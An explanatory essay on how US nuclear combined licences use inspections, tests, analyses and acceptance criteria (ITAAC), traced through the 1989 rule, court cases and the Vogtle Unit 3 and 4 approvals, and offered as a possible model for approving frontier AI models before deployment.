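# Acceptance tests in US combined reactor licences as a model for approving frontier AI

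## How US reactor licensing moved from two approvals to one

A combined licence from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates civilian nuclear power, lets a company build a reactor and, on stated conditions, operate it. The NRC grants the licence before construction. The licence lists the checks that the finished plant has to pass, called inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC). The company may not operate the plant until the NRC has formally found that the plant meets every acceptance criterion. The NRC made that finding for Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia on 3 August 2022, according to its *Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC)*.

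The NRC created the combined licence in 1989. Until then, a company needed two approvals, years apart, and most features of the combined licence address complaints about that older process. The combined licence could also be a template for approving the most capable AI models, whose developers, like reactor companies, commit large sums before there is a finished product to inspect.

### The two-step route

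The older route is Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 50). A company first applied for a construction permit. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the application had to include design information, data on the site, and an account of hypothetical accidents and the features that would prevent them or limit their effects. The design could still be preliminary, according to an NRC brochure. The NRC's staff and then an independent advisory committee reviewed the application, and a three-member licensing board held a public hearing, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required. Towards the end of construction, the company submitted the final design and the plant's operating and emergency procedures, and applied for an operating licence. A hearing was not automatic at this stage, but anyone whose interests the licence might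 affect could request one.

Judge Sentelle of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the effect of this in *Nuclear Information Resource Service v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). Companies designed their plants while building them, and the NRC added requirements as construction continued and plans changed. He quoted a 1981 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which had found that nearly every American reactor had a unique design. That made it hard to verify the safety of any single plant or to apply safety lessons from one plant to another.

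The other complaint was about cost. According to a later NRC paper, opponents could reargue at the operating-licence stage matters that the NRC had already decided at the construction-permit stage, and this substantially raised the cost of building and running plants. Industry representatives had raised the worry at a congressional hearing in May 1954, the year of the Act. According to the preamble to the 1989 rule, in the Federal Register, they objected to completing a plant under a "mere construction permit", with no assurance that a licence to operate it would follow. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, still gives that risk as the reason for the 1989 reform.

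At Seabrook, in New Hampshire, construction could continue while a dispute over evacuation remained unresolved. Opponents argued that the surrounding area could not be evacuated in an emergency, and they asked the NRC for a hearing on revoking the construction permit. The NRC refused. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. NRC* (1982) records that the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in October 1982 because the owner had not violated its permit and construction by itself endangered nobody. In 1984 the same court held that the NRC could not issue an operating licence for a reactor until it had held a hearing on the results of emergency exercises, if anyone requested one, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1984). This made a late dispute over emergency planning almost certain for any plant with determined opponents.

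The Seabrook reactor had already run by June 1989, when an NRC official told the utility to obtain the agency's agreement before restarting it. In July, opponents asked the NRC to admit a new objection or reopen the record, according to papers in the agency's Seabrook file. In January 1991 the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the decision to give the full-power licence immediate effect, rejecting all but one of the challengers' arguments, according to the NRC solicitor's report to the commissioners (Cordes (1991), *Litigation Report 1991-02*). The ruling favoured the owners, but they had built the plant without knowing whether the NRC would let them use it.

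It is harder to say how much harm the two-step route did overall. An older NRC count lists about 100 plants that began licensing but never completed it, for "various reasons", and the NRC wrote in 1989 that the future of nuclear power also depended on economic trends, plant reliability and politics. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), an anti-nuclear group, defended the two-step process, arguing that it had cured many problems in the existing reactors. The NRC replied that those problems had come to light because somebody had to settle the design and make construction match it before the plant operated, and that a single licence could require the same.

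### What the 1989 rule added

For more than a decade the NRC had been asking Congress for new licensing legislation. Members of Congress kept asking how much of it needed a statute, and in answering them the agency came to think that it could make most of the changes without new legislation. An NRC paper on the draft rule describes an attempt to put as much of the proposed legislation into regulations as existing law allowed. The final rule appeared on 18 April 1989 as 10 CFR Part 52. It left Part 50 in force, so a company could still choose the two-step route, as the preamble to a later revision confirms (Federal Register, 2007).

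Part 52 contains several approvals that a company can use together. An early site permit, which lasted ten to twenty years under the 1989 rule, settles whether a location is suitable before anyone has chosen a reactor for it. A design certification, which lasted fifteen years under the same rule, approves a standard reactor design that any number of later applications can reference. The NRC issues a certification as a regulation, after public comment, so the design's vendor does not own it the way a company owns a licence.

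An applicant for a combined licence has to supply far more detail about the final design than was required for a construction permit. If the application references a certified design, the NRC treats the design questions as resolved and reviews only whether the design suits the site. If the applicant also holds an early site permit, it only has to show that the design falls within the permit's limits.

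The NRC was strict about which designs it would certify. For reactors that evolved from those already running, it required a design of the whole plant apart from site-specific elements, since experience had shown that equipment outside the reactor's own systems could affect its safety. It required further evidence for novel designs. Water-cooled reactors with new passive safety features, which depend less on active equipment, would need some combination of experience, tests and analysis. Designs without ordinary water cooling would probably need a full-scale prototype, because nobody had licensed and operated their safety features in the United States. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, objected with some force that this would push companies towards familiar designs and away from safer ones. The NRC answered that companies could share the cost of a prototype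 and run it commercially. It kept the requirement, since it would settle safety questions early only where it had the evidence to do so.

### What remains open after construction

Commenters on the rule disagreed most sharply about what hearing, if any, should take place between construction and operation. The Department of Energy wanted none. The NRC's draft would have let opponents argue at that stage that the site or design should change because of significant new information. The Nuclear Utility Management and Resources Council, an industry body, replied that "no one could seriously consider ordering a new plant" on those terms. On the other side, the Union of Concerned Scientists called a licensing proceeding without uncertainty a sham, and Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy suggested that a perfectly fair proceeding would give each party a 50% chance of winning.

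The NRC responded to that last remark in a footnote. If opponents could contest every design question twice, with even odds each time, they would have a 75% chance (1 − ½ × ½) of winning at least once, which is unfair by the group's own standard. The arithmetic is a debating point, since safety hearings are not coin tosses, but the policy behind it was serious. The NRC wrote that "Part 52 does not remove uncertainty, it simply reallocates it" to the beginning of the process.

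The final rule did this by splitting one legal finding in two. Under the Atomic Energy Act the NRC must find, before a plant operates, that the company has built it and will operate it in conformity with its application, the Act and the regulations. Part 52 divides the work as follows:

- Before it issues the combined licence, the NRC finds that meeting the acceptance criteria will provide reasonable assurance of that conformity. Reasonable assurance is the legal standard of confidence in safety, and it is less than certainty. Opponents can contest this finding, and the criteria themselves, at the licence hearing.
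- After construction, the NRC finds whether the plant in fact meets the criteria. A hearing at this stage covers only that.

Under a combined licence, the company brings a nearly complete design and argues about its safety before spending most of the money. In return, the only licensing question left at the end is whether the plant matches what the NRC approved. The public gets a full hearing early and gives up a second full hearing later. This makes the list of criteria critical, because the final check does not cover any hazard left off it.

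The NRC knew of two weak points. The first was that some criteria might take judgement to apply. The Department of Energy had argued that, under general administrative law, findings based on tests and inspections need no hearing. The NRC agreed where a finding rested solely on such results, but it had not yet taken any plant through the process and would not assume that every finding would be free of judgement. It also warned that trying to write every criterion so that it took no judgement to apply could badly delay the licence hearing. The second weak point was new information. Anyone who thought the licence terms had become inadequate could petition the NRC to change them, and the NRC had to consider the petition but did not have to hold a hearing.

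### The court challenge and the 1992 Act

NIRS and other citizens' groups sued. In *Nuclear Information and Resource Service v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1990), a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit accepted combined licences but struck down the two provisions that governed hearings and findings after construction. Chief Judge Wald reasoned that showing a plant conforms to its licence does not show that it conforms to the Act. During the years of construction, a similar plant may develop problems, geologists may learn something new about the site, or the local population may grow, and no earlier hearing could have considered these developments. She added that the danger was greater under Part 52 because the rule encouraged designs with which the NRC had little experience.

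In March 1991 the D.C. Circuit vacated the panel's judgment and agreed to rehear the case before all its judges (*Nuclear Information Resource Service v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, 1991). In 1992 a majority upheld the whole rule. Sentelle, who had sat on the original panel, wrote the opinion. He held that the Act required a hearing but did not specify its contents, and courts at the time accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Every material issue would still be heard at some stage, he reasoned, and the petition procedure was enough to deal with new information, especially as a court could review the refusal of a petition.

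Wald, now dissenting with two colleagues, answered that the rule denied a hearing even to people who could show that changed circumstances had made the plant unsafe. She seems right about the rule's effect, and the majority did not really dispute it. The judges disagreed about whether a petition, which the NRC may turn down without a hearing, is an adequate remedy.

Wald also called the case moot for practical purposes, since both houses of Congress had already approved legislation to the same effect. The Energy Policy Act became law on 24 October 1992. Notes in the U.S. Code show that it added two provisions to the Atomic Energy Act, section 185 b on combined licences and section 189 a(1)(B) on hearings, for applications filed after 8 May 1991. Since then, the scheme has rested on these provisions rather than on the NRC's reading of the earlier law. In 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor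 Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed a broad revision of Parts 50 and 52. Among other changes, it would set thresholds for the design changes that the agency can demand once construction is under way.

### Building and testing an AI model

A frontier model, an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time, is also expensive to build before anyone can use it. In a training run, a developer feeds very large amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, and software gradually changes those numbers until the network's outputs score well against the data. The model's abilities come from this process rather than being written in one at a time, and developers learn much of what a model can do by trying it. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples or graded answers. Developers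 use it to make a model follow instructions, refuse certain requests or do better at particular kinds of work.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer system or whether it keeps to the limits its user sets. Deployment means putting the model to use, whether with the public, with selected customers or inside the developer's own company. On the reactor pattern, training corresponds to construction, evaluations to the inspections and tests, and deployment to operation. A regulator would approve a training run from a plan, specify in the approval what results the finished model must achieve after any fine-tuning, and forbid deployment until the model had achieved them. The NRC can attempt this for a reactor because it has a detailed design to judge before construction and can name in advance the measurements that would show whether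 the builder followed it. To set such criteria for a frontier model, a regulator would need an equivalent to that design and those measurements before the model exists.

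## What an acceptance criterion in a combined licence says

Most of the Vogtle Unit 3 licence consists of things to check. When the NRC issued it in February 2012, the licence itself was 18 pages long and Appendix C, which contains the ITAAC, was 478, according to the NRC's list of the documents. Each entry is a row in a three-column table. The first column gives a design commitment, which is a feature of the approved design that the company has to verify in the finished plant. The second gives the inspection, test or analysis that will verify it, and the third gives the acceptance criterion, which is the result that counts as success.

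The same entries appear in *VEGP 3&4 Tier 1* (2022), the top tier of the plant's design description. The two texts have to remain consistent. Southern Nuclear, which operates Vogtle, proposed a change to Tier 1 together with the corresponding change to Appendix C in its 2021 draft *Request for License Amendment and Exemption*.

Tier 1 defines inspections, tests and analyses broadly. An inspection can be a measurement, a walk through the plant or a review of records based on direct observation. A test means operating the equipment or putting it under specified conditions. An analysis is a calculation or an engineering evaluation, which can include a comparison with similar equipment elsewhere. Many of the checks concern the plant "as built", which means the equipment in its final position. The company may still rely on an earlier measurement, for example one made at a factory, if it can justify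 this technically and nothing that happens afterwards would alter the result.

In Nuclear Engineering International, three NRC staff members explained the purpose of the format. If the company and the NRC fix the list before construction, licensing is more predictable because both know what the company will verify, by what method, and what result it needs.

### Three entries from Vogtle

Vogtle's new reactors are AP1000s, a Westinghouse design that relies heavily on passive safety features. The three entries below, in simplified wording, all concern the passive core cooling system, which keeps the fuel cool in an accident with little help from powered equipment.

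| Design commitment | Inspection, test or analysis | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The system supplies water and boron to the reactor during the accidents considered in the design. | Inspect the height of the large water tank inside the containment building. | The inside bottom of the tank is at least 3.4 feet (1.0 metre) above the centre of the nozzle through which water enters the reactor vessel. |
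| The system removes decay heat during those accidents. | Run hot reactor water through the heat exchanger, starting at 350°F (177°C) or above and continuing until it falls to 250°F (121°C) or below. Calculate the heat transfer from the measurements. | A report concludes that the exchanger transfers at least 84.6 million Btu an hour at stated water temperatures, with an allowance for plugged tubes. |
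| Equipment that has to survive an earthquake can withstand the design earthquake and still do its safety job. | Carry out tests on sample equipment, analyses, or both. | A report concludes that the equipment can withstand those loads without losing its safety function. |

The tank's height matters because its water flows into the reactor by gravity. Other parts of the same entry set the tank's minimum volume, the heights of two other tanks, and the slope of certain pipes, which may not dip on the way to their highest point. NRC staff members wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that checks like these matter because the natural forces that drive water through a passive system are weak compared with the resistance of the pipes, and some causes of poor flow are hard to find and correct once the plant is built.

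The heat exchanger removes decay heat, the heat that nuclear fuel goes on producing after the chain reaction has stopped. The required 84.6 million Btu an hour is about 25 megawatts, or 0.7% of the reactor's rated thermal output of 3,400 megawatts. The exchanger would carry more heat at the start of an accident, when the water would be much hotter. The reactor has no fuel in it during the test, so engineers measure the exchanger at temperatures they can reach and then adjust the result by calculation.

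In an accident, the exchanger also has to work with the reactor's pumps stopped, when water circulates only because hot water rises and cooler water sinks. Southern Nuclear asked the NRC to let it replace a natural-circulation test in this entry with a forced-flow test, and the 2022 text specifies that the pumps are running during the test. A separate inspection covers some of the difference. It requires the top of the exchanger to be at least 26.3 feet (8.0 metres) above the pipe that carries hot water out of the reactor, and that height drives natural circulation. The case that the exchanger would work in an accident therefore rests on a measured heat transfer, a measured height and a calculation that connects them.

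Nobody can shake a finished nuclear plant to test whether it would survive an earthquake, so the third entry relies on indirect evidence. Besides the step in the table, it requires two inspections. One confirms that the equipment is on the "nuclear island", the group of buildings around the reactor. The other checks for a report showing that the installed equipment, including the anchorage that holds it in place, falls within the conditions that the engineers tested or analysed. Without the second inspection, the evidence would cover only a laboratory sample or a computer model, and a badly anchored cabinet could pass.

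Some valves in the system pose a similar problem, because an explosive charge opens them and can fire only once. The entries for these squib valves require two kinds of test and an inspection. One test checks, without firing the valve, that the control room can send an electrical signal to its leads strong enough to set it off. Other tests, which may use sample valves of the same type, show that such a valve opens under the conditions it was designed for. The inspection confirms that the installed valves match the tested ones. The company never has to see an installed valve open, but the argument is still fairly good, because valves of one type from one manufacturer ought to behave alike.

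### Criteria that call for a report

Many of the criteria begin with the phrase "A report exists and concludes that". *VEGP 3&4 Tier 1* requires the documents to show that the plant meets the design commitment. They can be records such as test reports, calculation notes, certified data sheets or quality assurance records. The company, its vendors or its contractors can do the work at any time before loading fuel. They can do it before the NRC issues the licence if the equipment does not have to be in its final position.

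Under one of the general provisions, the company may choose the temperature or other conditions for a test if the entry does not state them. The middle column therefore matters as much as the right-hand one. The heat exchanger's 84.6 million Btu an hour would mean little if the entry did not also fix the water temperatures.

The criteria also differ in how much judgement they need. A surveyor can measure whether a tank is 3.4 feet above a nozzle, but the entry on thermal insulation requires more judgement. For the reactor vessel and certain other equipment, it names metal reflective insulation "or a suitable equivalent". If the company uses something else, a report has to conclude that the substitute is suitable, and competent engineers could disagree about that. The NRC anticipated this in 1989, when it declined to assume that every final finding would be free of judgement.

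The NRC accepts the same compromise in its later guidance for reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant. *Post-manufacturing and construction Inspection, Testing, and Analysis Program* (2024) recommends objective, unambiguous criteria, with numbers where possible. It allows more general criteria where the supporting safety analysis is too detailed to reduce to a short check. In those cases, NRC reviewers should make sure that there are adequate controls on how the company produces the report.

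### "Necessary and sufficient"

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuance of combined licenses* (10 CFR 52.97(b)) requires the NRC to identify in the licence the inspections, tests and analyses that the company will perform, and the acceptance criteria. Meeting those criteria must be "necessary and sufficient" for reasonable assurance that the plant's construction and operation conform to the licence, the Atomic Energy Act and the NRC's regulations. Section 185 b of the Act contains the same requirement.

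The word "sufficient" matters more to the company. It means that the NRC cannot add to the list at the end of construction just because it wants another test.

The word "necessary" excludes checks that add nothing to the assurance. The NRC does not seem to have applied this limit very strictly, since the original list for Unit 3 contained duplicates. According to the NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document*, which explains the agency's final finding for the unit, the licence began with 875 entries and ended with 398. During construction, the NRC approved changes that removed duplicates and merged some entries, among other things. Because one merged entry can cover several old ones, the drop does not show that the NRC halved what it checked.

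An entry can also specify less than the drawings behind it. One entry requires the inlet diffuser in each core makeup tank, a part that water passes through on its way in, to have a flow area of at least 165 square inches. Southern Nuclear reported that it had met this criterion in a closure notice in the NRC's files. The notice's references include a deviation notice about diffusers that had deformed during welding. The diffusers differed somewhat from the plan, but the criterion covered only their flow area.

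Of the original 875 entries, 819 came from the certified AP1000 design and 56 were specific to the Vogtle site. About 94% of the list was ready before anyone applied it to this plant, and another company ordering an AP1000 would have started from the same 819 entries. When the NRC issues a combined licence, it can state that some criteria from a certified design or an early site permit have already been met and leave them out.

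A list of physical checks can less easily satisfy the part of the rule about future operation, because measuring a tank doesn't show how well people will run the plant in ten years' time. Under the NRC's 2024 guidance, ITAAC need not cover operational programmes other than emergency planning. Assurance about operation therefore has to come largely from the rest of the licence, and the ITAAC entries are "sufficient" only in combination with it.

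### Conformity to a design, not safety from scratch

To issue a combined licence, the NRC has to find that the application meets the Act and the regulations, that the applicant is technically and financially qualified, and that the licence will not be "inimical" to public health and safety. It therefore has to settle whether the design is safe before it issues the licence. Much of the argument for the design's safety rests on a safety analysis, a set of calculations of how the plant would behave in various accidents. These calculations rely on assumptions about the plant, and the acceptance criteria restate the important ones as conditions that someone can check.

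The flow tests show what this means in practice. Each core makeup tank injects water into the reactor through a pipe, and the entry limits the pipe's resistance to flow, *R*. The relation is

*h* = *R* × *Q*²,

where *h* is the height of water needed to push a flow *Q* through the pipe. The criterion requires *R* to be at least 1.81 × 10⁻⁵ and at most 2.25 × 10⁻⁵, with *h* in feet and *Q* in gallons per minute. For a given height of water, the flow can therefore vary by about 11% between the two limits.

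The upper limit on resistance guards against a blocked pipe, which would be dangerous. The plant would also fail the test if water ran through the pipe too easily, probably because the tank would then run out sooner than it did in the accident sequence the NRC reviewed. The criterion requires the plant to match its design closely enough for the safety analysis to apply, so a plant gets no credit for doing better than the design on one measure.

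A plant can therefore pass every entry and still be unsafe if the safety analysis is wrong. If the analysts had underestimated the decay heat in some accident, for example, the heat exchanger would transfer the heat specified in the criterion but would be too small. The wider test programme offers some protection. According to the NRC's 2024 guidance, one of its purposes is to collect data from the finished plant to verify the assumptions and models in the analysis. But that can only correct errors that show up under test conditions.

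The entries also do not check conformity to every detail. Tier 2, the level below Tier 1, contains much of the supporting information, including how the company will carry out the inspections, tests and analyses. Under a design certification rule that FindLaw reproduces, following Tier 2 is enough to comply with Tier 1, but it is not the only acceptable way, and a company can depart from Tier 2 through a set procedure. Tier 1 also allows the finished plant to differ from its figures, unless they specify otherwise, as long as the differences do not harm the safety functions described in the text.

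### Quality assurance, start-up tests and technical specifications

ITAAC are one of several kinds of check on a new reactor, and they make more sense next to the others.

Quality assurance covers the whole process of designing and building the plant. Under Appendix B of Part 50, a company must control changes to the design, inspect work as it proceeds and run tests under written procedures. These requirements apply under both licensing routes and cover far more work than the ITAAC do. A weld can have a quality assurance record without having its own entry in the licence. The two overlap a good deal, and the company may also use a quality assurance inspection to satisfy an ITAAC entry. After a system passes, quality assurance helps to keep it in the same condition.

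The company also has to run a programme of tests on the plant's systems, which the NRC divides into two parts. Preoperational tests take place before the company loads fuel into the reactor, and many of them also serve as ITAAC tests. Start-up tests, which ITAAC do not cover, take place while the company loads the fuel, starts the first chain reaction and raises the power in stages. In the start-up tests, operators measure how strongly the control rods affect the reaction, how quickly the reactor shuts down, and how the plant responds when the turbine trips or normal power fails.

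Because of this division, the NRC makes the 103(g) finding, its formal finding at the end of construction, before anyone has seen the reactor run. The phrase "acceptance test" can obscure this, but no ITAAC entry can measure how a chain reaction behaves in the finished core. For that, the NRC relies on the design review and on start-up tests that begin at low power, where a surprise should do less harm. The 2024 guidance includes the performance of first-of-a-kind equipment and passive safety features in these later tests.

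Technical specifications are the rules for running the plant, such as which safety equipment has to be working and what operators must do when it is not. At Vogtle they filled 283 pages in 2012. They are separate terms of the licence under 10 CFR 52.97(c), and for Unit 3 they took effect when the NRC made the 103(g) finding. According to the NRC's basis document, the ITAAC stopped being requirements at the same moment. A valve that opened within 20 seconds in its ITAAC test has permanently satisfied that entry, so any duty to keep it working afterwards has to come from other requirements.

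### Designs that are unfinished at approval

The tank, the heat exchanger and the valves all had finished designs when the NRC approved them. The 1989 rule was meant to make this normal, but vendors could not sensibly finish every design before certification. Digital controls and control-room displays change quickly, so a design frozen at certification could be obsolete before anyone ordered a reactor. Detailed piping calculations depend on the exact equipment the builder later buys.

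The NRC dealt with unfinished parts of a design through a special kind of entry called design acceptance criteria. These set out how the designers must complete the part and what the completed design has to satisfy. The NRC accepted them in a few areas, including digital controls, control-room design and piping. The company later shows that it has met them in much the same way as it shows that a tank is at the right height.

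The lists show traces of this. NRC staff ranked 1,254 entries for one new reactor design by their importance to safety. Most of the entries corresponded to a plant system, but some concerned a design activity such as software development, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Vogtle's Tier 1 has a section on human factors engineering, which means fitting controls and displays to the people who use them. The section's diagram shows a process of design and implementation rather than a piece of equipment.

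A serious objection to approving a design on these terms is that the design may never get a full hearing. If the control system does not yet exist at the time of the licence hearing, opponents can challenge only the plan for designing it. By the time the design exists, only the narrow hearing on the criteria is left. Meeting a criterion about process is also weaker evidence than meeting one about the product, because a team can follow every approved step and still write bad software.

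The defence is that the NRC judges in advance that any design which meets the criteria will be safe enough. This is convincing for piping, where engineers have a long-established code from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, with rules for design, welding and pressure tests. For certain pipes, one of Vogtle's entries lets the company either show that they meet the criteria for leaking before they break, or evaluate how the plant is protected from the effects of a break. The NRC can accept either because it could review both in advance. Software has no comparable set of rules that reliably separates good designs from bad ones, so the defence is weaker there, and an AI model before training is closer to software than to piping.

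Several developers of new reactor types have gone back to the two-step route, where the problem is less acute. Kairos Power's project in Tennessee, TerraPower's in Wyoming and X-energy's in Texas all began with applications for construction permits under Part 50. The likely attraction is that a company can start building before it has finished the design. Oklo, which is developing a small fast reactor, instead applied for a combined licence in 2020. The NRC denied the application in 2022 because it lacked information about possible accidents and the plant's safety equipment.

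Part 50 does not require ITAAC, but before the NRC issues an operating licence, it must still find that the company has substantially completed the plant in conformity with the construction permit and the application "as amended". The company can therefore revise its design during construction and have the NRC judge the plant against the revised version. The design itself is still open to review at that stage.

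## How completed criteria are checked before fuel is loaded

Under 10 CFR 52.99, a company with a combined licence may design, buy, build and test equipment "at its own risk" before the NRC has found that the plant meets any of the acceptance criteria. If the equipment later fails, the company bears the cost of fixing it. The current rule is in *Inspection during construction; ITAAC schedules and notifications; NRC notices*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

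The company must give the NRC a schedule of its inspections, tests and analyses within a year of receiving the licence, or by the start of construction if that is later. It updates the schedule every six months, then every 30 days in the last year before it plans to load fuel. The NRC uses the schedule to time its own inspections, since steel reinforcement, for example, is hard to inspect once concrete covers it.

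In 1989 the NRC envisaged a "sign-as-you-go" process, according to its *Requirements for Maintenance of Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria* (2012). NRC staff would sign off pieces of work during construction, but the agency would make no formal finding until the plant was complete. Each sign-off is therefore provisional, and much of the later procedure deals with problems that can arise between the sign-off and the finding.

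### Closure notifications

When the company has finished an entry, it sends the NRC a closure notification reporting that it has done the required work and met the criterion. It must also summarise its grounds for saying so, clearly enough for a "reasonable person" to follow. In the industry guideline that the NRC approved, this means someone who already knows the regulations and the engineering.

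At Vogtle Unit 3, NRC staff reviewed every notification. According to the NRC's basis document for the unit, the reviewers checked, among other things, that:

- the entry matched the current licence word for word;
- the company had done every kind of work that the entry called for;
- its method was sound, and someone could repeat it without significantly changing the result;
- the reported result satisfied the whole criterion;
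- NRC inspectors had finished any inspection they had planned for the entry, and no defect they had found was still open.

When an entry called for both an inspection and an analysis and the company reported only the inspection, the staff rejected the notification and the company had to send a new one. Under the NRC's *Guidance for ITAAC Closure Under 10 CFR Part 52* (2015), a company can add missing information and resubmit the notification. If the plant has not met the criterion, the company has to rework the equipment and repeat the inspections, tests or analyses.

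The reviewers checked paperwork. They did not repeat the tests or examine the engineering in depth, and they relied on inspectors to find out whether the company had done the work as described. The company kept the supporting records at the plant in a "completion package" for each entry, and inspectors compared a sample of the notifications with these packages. A false but well-written notification could therefore pass the review if inspectors had not looked at the work or the records behind it.

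Some entries will still be open late in the project, because the company can test many systems only when the plant is nearly complete. For every entry still open 225 days before the planned fuel loading, the company must send a different notice that describes the procedures and methods it will use and shows why it expects to meet the criterion. These notices mainly give the public enough information to decide whether to request a hearing. The NRC did not have to review the notices for Unit 3, but did so at Southern Nuclear's request. The reviews revealed disagreements about what some entries meant early enough to settle them.

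### How the NRC chooses what to inspect

The NRC reviewed all the notifications for Unit 3 but selected only about 37% of the entries for inspection. If that percentage applies to the final list of 398, that is roughly 147 entries. Even for these, inspectors looked at only a sample of the equipment, so they did not have to examine every valve in an entry that covered dozens.

The staff first sorted the entries into a grid, with 19 rows for kinds of equipment or activity, such as piping, valves, electrical cables and security, and six columns for kinds of work, such as welding and operational testing. Entries in the same cell formed a "family" that inspectors could approach in a similar way. Experts then rated the entries using the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method that turns comparisons into numerical weights. The rating measured how much assurance the NRC would gain from inspecting an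 entry, not how important the equipment was. The NRC selected entries with a rating of 0.4 or more. At first it also selected every entry on security, emergency planning and design acceptance criteria.

The NRC cut back the selection in early 2020, describing the change in the Unit 3 basis document as a way to concentrate on the areas of greatest risk and avoid duplicate inspections. According to a template for such documents in the NRC's files, the staff dropped the policies of inspecting all the emergency and security entries and at least one entry from every family. The change may have been a sensible use of inspectors' time, but it weakens the NRC's claim, still in the basis document, that the inspections represented the whole list.

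Sampling is much better at detecting a careless company than at finding one bad component. Suppose that the company had wrongly reported some of the 398 entries as complete, that the NRC picked 37% at random, and that its inspectors always recognised an error. They would miss a single bad entry 63% of the time. If there were five bad entries, they would miss all of them only about 10% of the time (0.63⁵ ≈ 0.10). The NRC did not choose at random, and it presumably did better on the equipment that matters most. It intended the sampling mainly to test whether it could trust the company's own system for completing and reporting the entries.

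Inspectors also looked beyond the selected entries. NRC inspectors stationed at the site read the company's records of problems every day, and others visited the factories that made equipment for the plant. In *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, Kelli Roberts, who managed the ITAAC programme for Southern Nuclear at Vogtle, put the total for Units 3 and 4 at 143,000 inspection hours by mid-2022, including indirect work.

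In 2018 the NRC staff audited their factory inspection reports on suppliers to the AP1000 projects and identified 18 more defects that bore on an acceptance criterion. Inspectors had found these defects, but the NRC had not recorded their connection to the ITAAC. It recorded the connection in time for Vogtle and verified the suppliers' corrections before closing the findings.

### When new information undermines a closed entry

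A company may close an entry years before it loads fuel. In the meantime, workers may repair or modify the equipment, or someone may discover that the original test was wrong. The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to find that the criteria "are met", in the present tense, so a pass several years earlier is not enough.

The 2012 maintenance rule covers this period. The NRC already required companies to report information with significant implications for public safety, but an error could undermine the evidence for one criterion without being that serious. The new rule requires a post-closure notification if new information "materially alters" the grounds for closing an entry, which means that it could influence the NRC's decision. The NRC gave five triggers:

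- The original notification contained a material error or omission.
- After a repair or other work, the company will check the equipment by a significantly different method from the one it first reported.
- An engineering change materially alters the case that the plant meets the criterion.
- The entry has to cover additional items.
- Something else the company does materially alters the grounds for closing the entry.

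Routine maintenance usually triggers none of these. If workers replace a valve's motor and repeat the original test, the company does not have to notify the NRC, but it probably would if it relied on a calculation instead. The NRC's guidance also tells companies to check, before changing a design, that the affected entries are still valid and still ensure that the equipment does what it was meant to do. The agency's independent advisory committee on reactor safety had asked for such a check. Without it, a company could redesign a system and keep passing a test that no longer measured anything useful.

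The notification is due only after the company has evaluated the problem, made any repairs, updated its records and decided whether the plant still meets the criterion. The NRC therefore receives a formal account of the problem and its solution together, and the public may hear of neither until then. The NRC encourages companies to get in touch earlier. Under the industry guideline, a company should voluntarily report the new information within seven days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it has already declared all the entries complete. Inspectors at the site also read the company's problem records every day, so the NRC can learn of a problem without a voluntary report.

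The NRC can also reopen a closed entry if any substantiated information invalidates it, whether that information comes from an inspection or a worker's allegation. The staff screened the allegations they received about Vogtle for relevance to the ITAAC, and checked that Southern Nuclear had resolved the relevant issues before the entries closed.

Under the 2012 rule, the staff treat a criterion as met if the company has met it at some time and gives the NRC confidence that it is still met, with no reasonable information to the contrary. A pump can therefore be in pieces for maintenance on the day of the final finding, as long as the work follows an approved programme and triggers no notification. Some such allowance is unavoidable, since a plant with thousands of components will always have something under repair. The final finding thus depends on trust in the company's maintenance system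 as well as on the condition of the plant that day.

Southern Nuclear sent post-closure notifications for only three entries at Unit 3. This could mean that it maintained the plant carefully or that the notification triggers are hard to meet.

### From the last entry to operation

Once every entry is closed, the company sends the NRC an "all ITAAC complete" notification. For Unit 3, this was a letter dated 29 July 2022 from Jamie Coleman, Southern Nuclear's regulatory affairs director for the new reactors. In *Notification of Completion of All ITAAC*, Coleman (2022) affirmed that the company had completed and was maintaining all the entries, and that it knew of no problem for which it still had to send a post-closure notification. She asked the NRC to make the 103(g) finding. The letter's text fills less than a page because the evidence was in the 398 notifications the NRC already had and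 in the completion packages at the site.

The commissioners had delegated the finding to the agency's staff in 2013. On 1 August 2022 Andrea Veil, who headed the NRC's reactor office, told the commissioners in *Finding in Accordance with 10 CFR 52.103(g)* (2022) that her staff had finished their reviews and inspections and planned to make the finding by 4 August. They made it on 3 August, and it took effect the same day, according to the NRC's *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc.; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2022). This was five days after the letter and nearly ten and a half years after the licence.

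The staff could act within five days only because they had been reviewing entries throughout construction and had prepared the documents well ahead. According to the sign-off sheet for Veil's memorandum, a technical editor cleared it in February 2021, when the owners still hoped to have Unit 3 in commercial operation that November. Some inspection paperwork was not finished until after the finding. NRC inspectors discussed the results of their third-quarter inspection with the company on 18 October 2022, and the report on that inspection contained the last documentation of ITAAC inspections carried out before the finding. The staff had these results when they made their decision and had summarised the outstanding inspections in the basis document, but an outsider could not have read the full reports on 3 August.

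Veil pointed out that, even after the finding, Southern Nuclear had to comply with its technical specifications and other licence conditions before loading fuel. The NRC does not verify that compliance as part of the 103(g) finding. The company loaded the fuel in October 2022. Start-up testing followed, and Unit 3 entered commercial operation at the end of July 2023, about a year after the finding.

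The NRC made the same finding for Unit 4 on 28 July 2023 (NRC, *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc.; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 4*, 2023). It again relied mainly on its review of the company's notifications and on its own inspections. Unit 4 entered commercial operation in April 2024.

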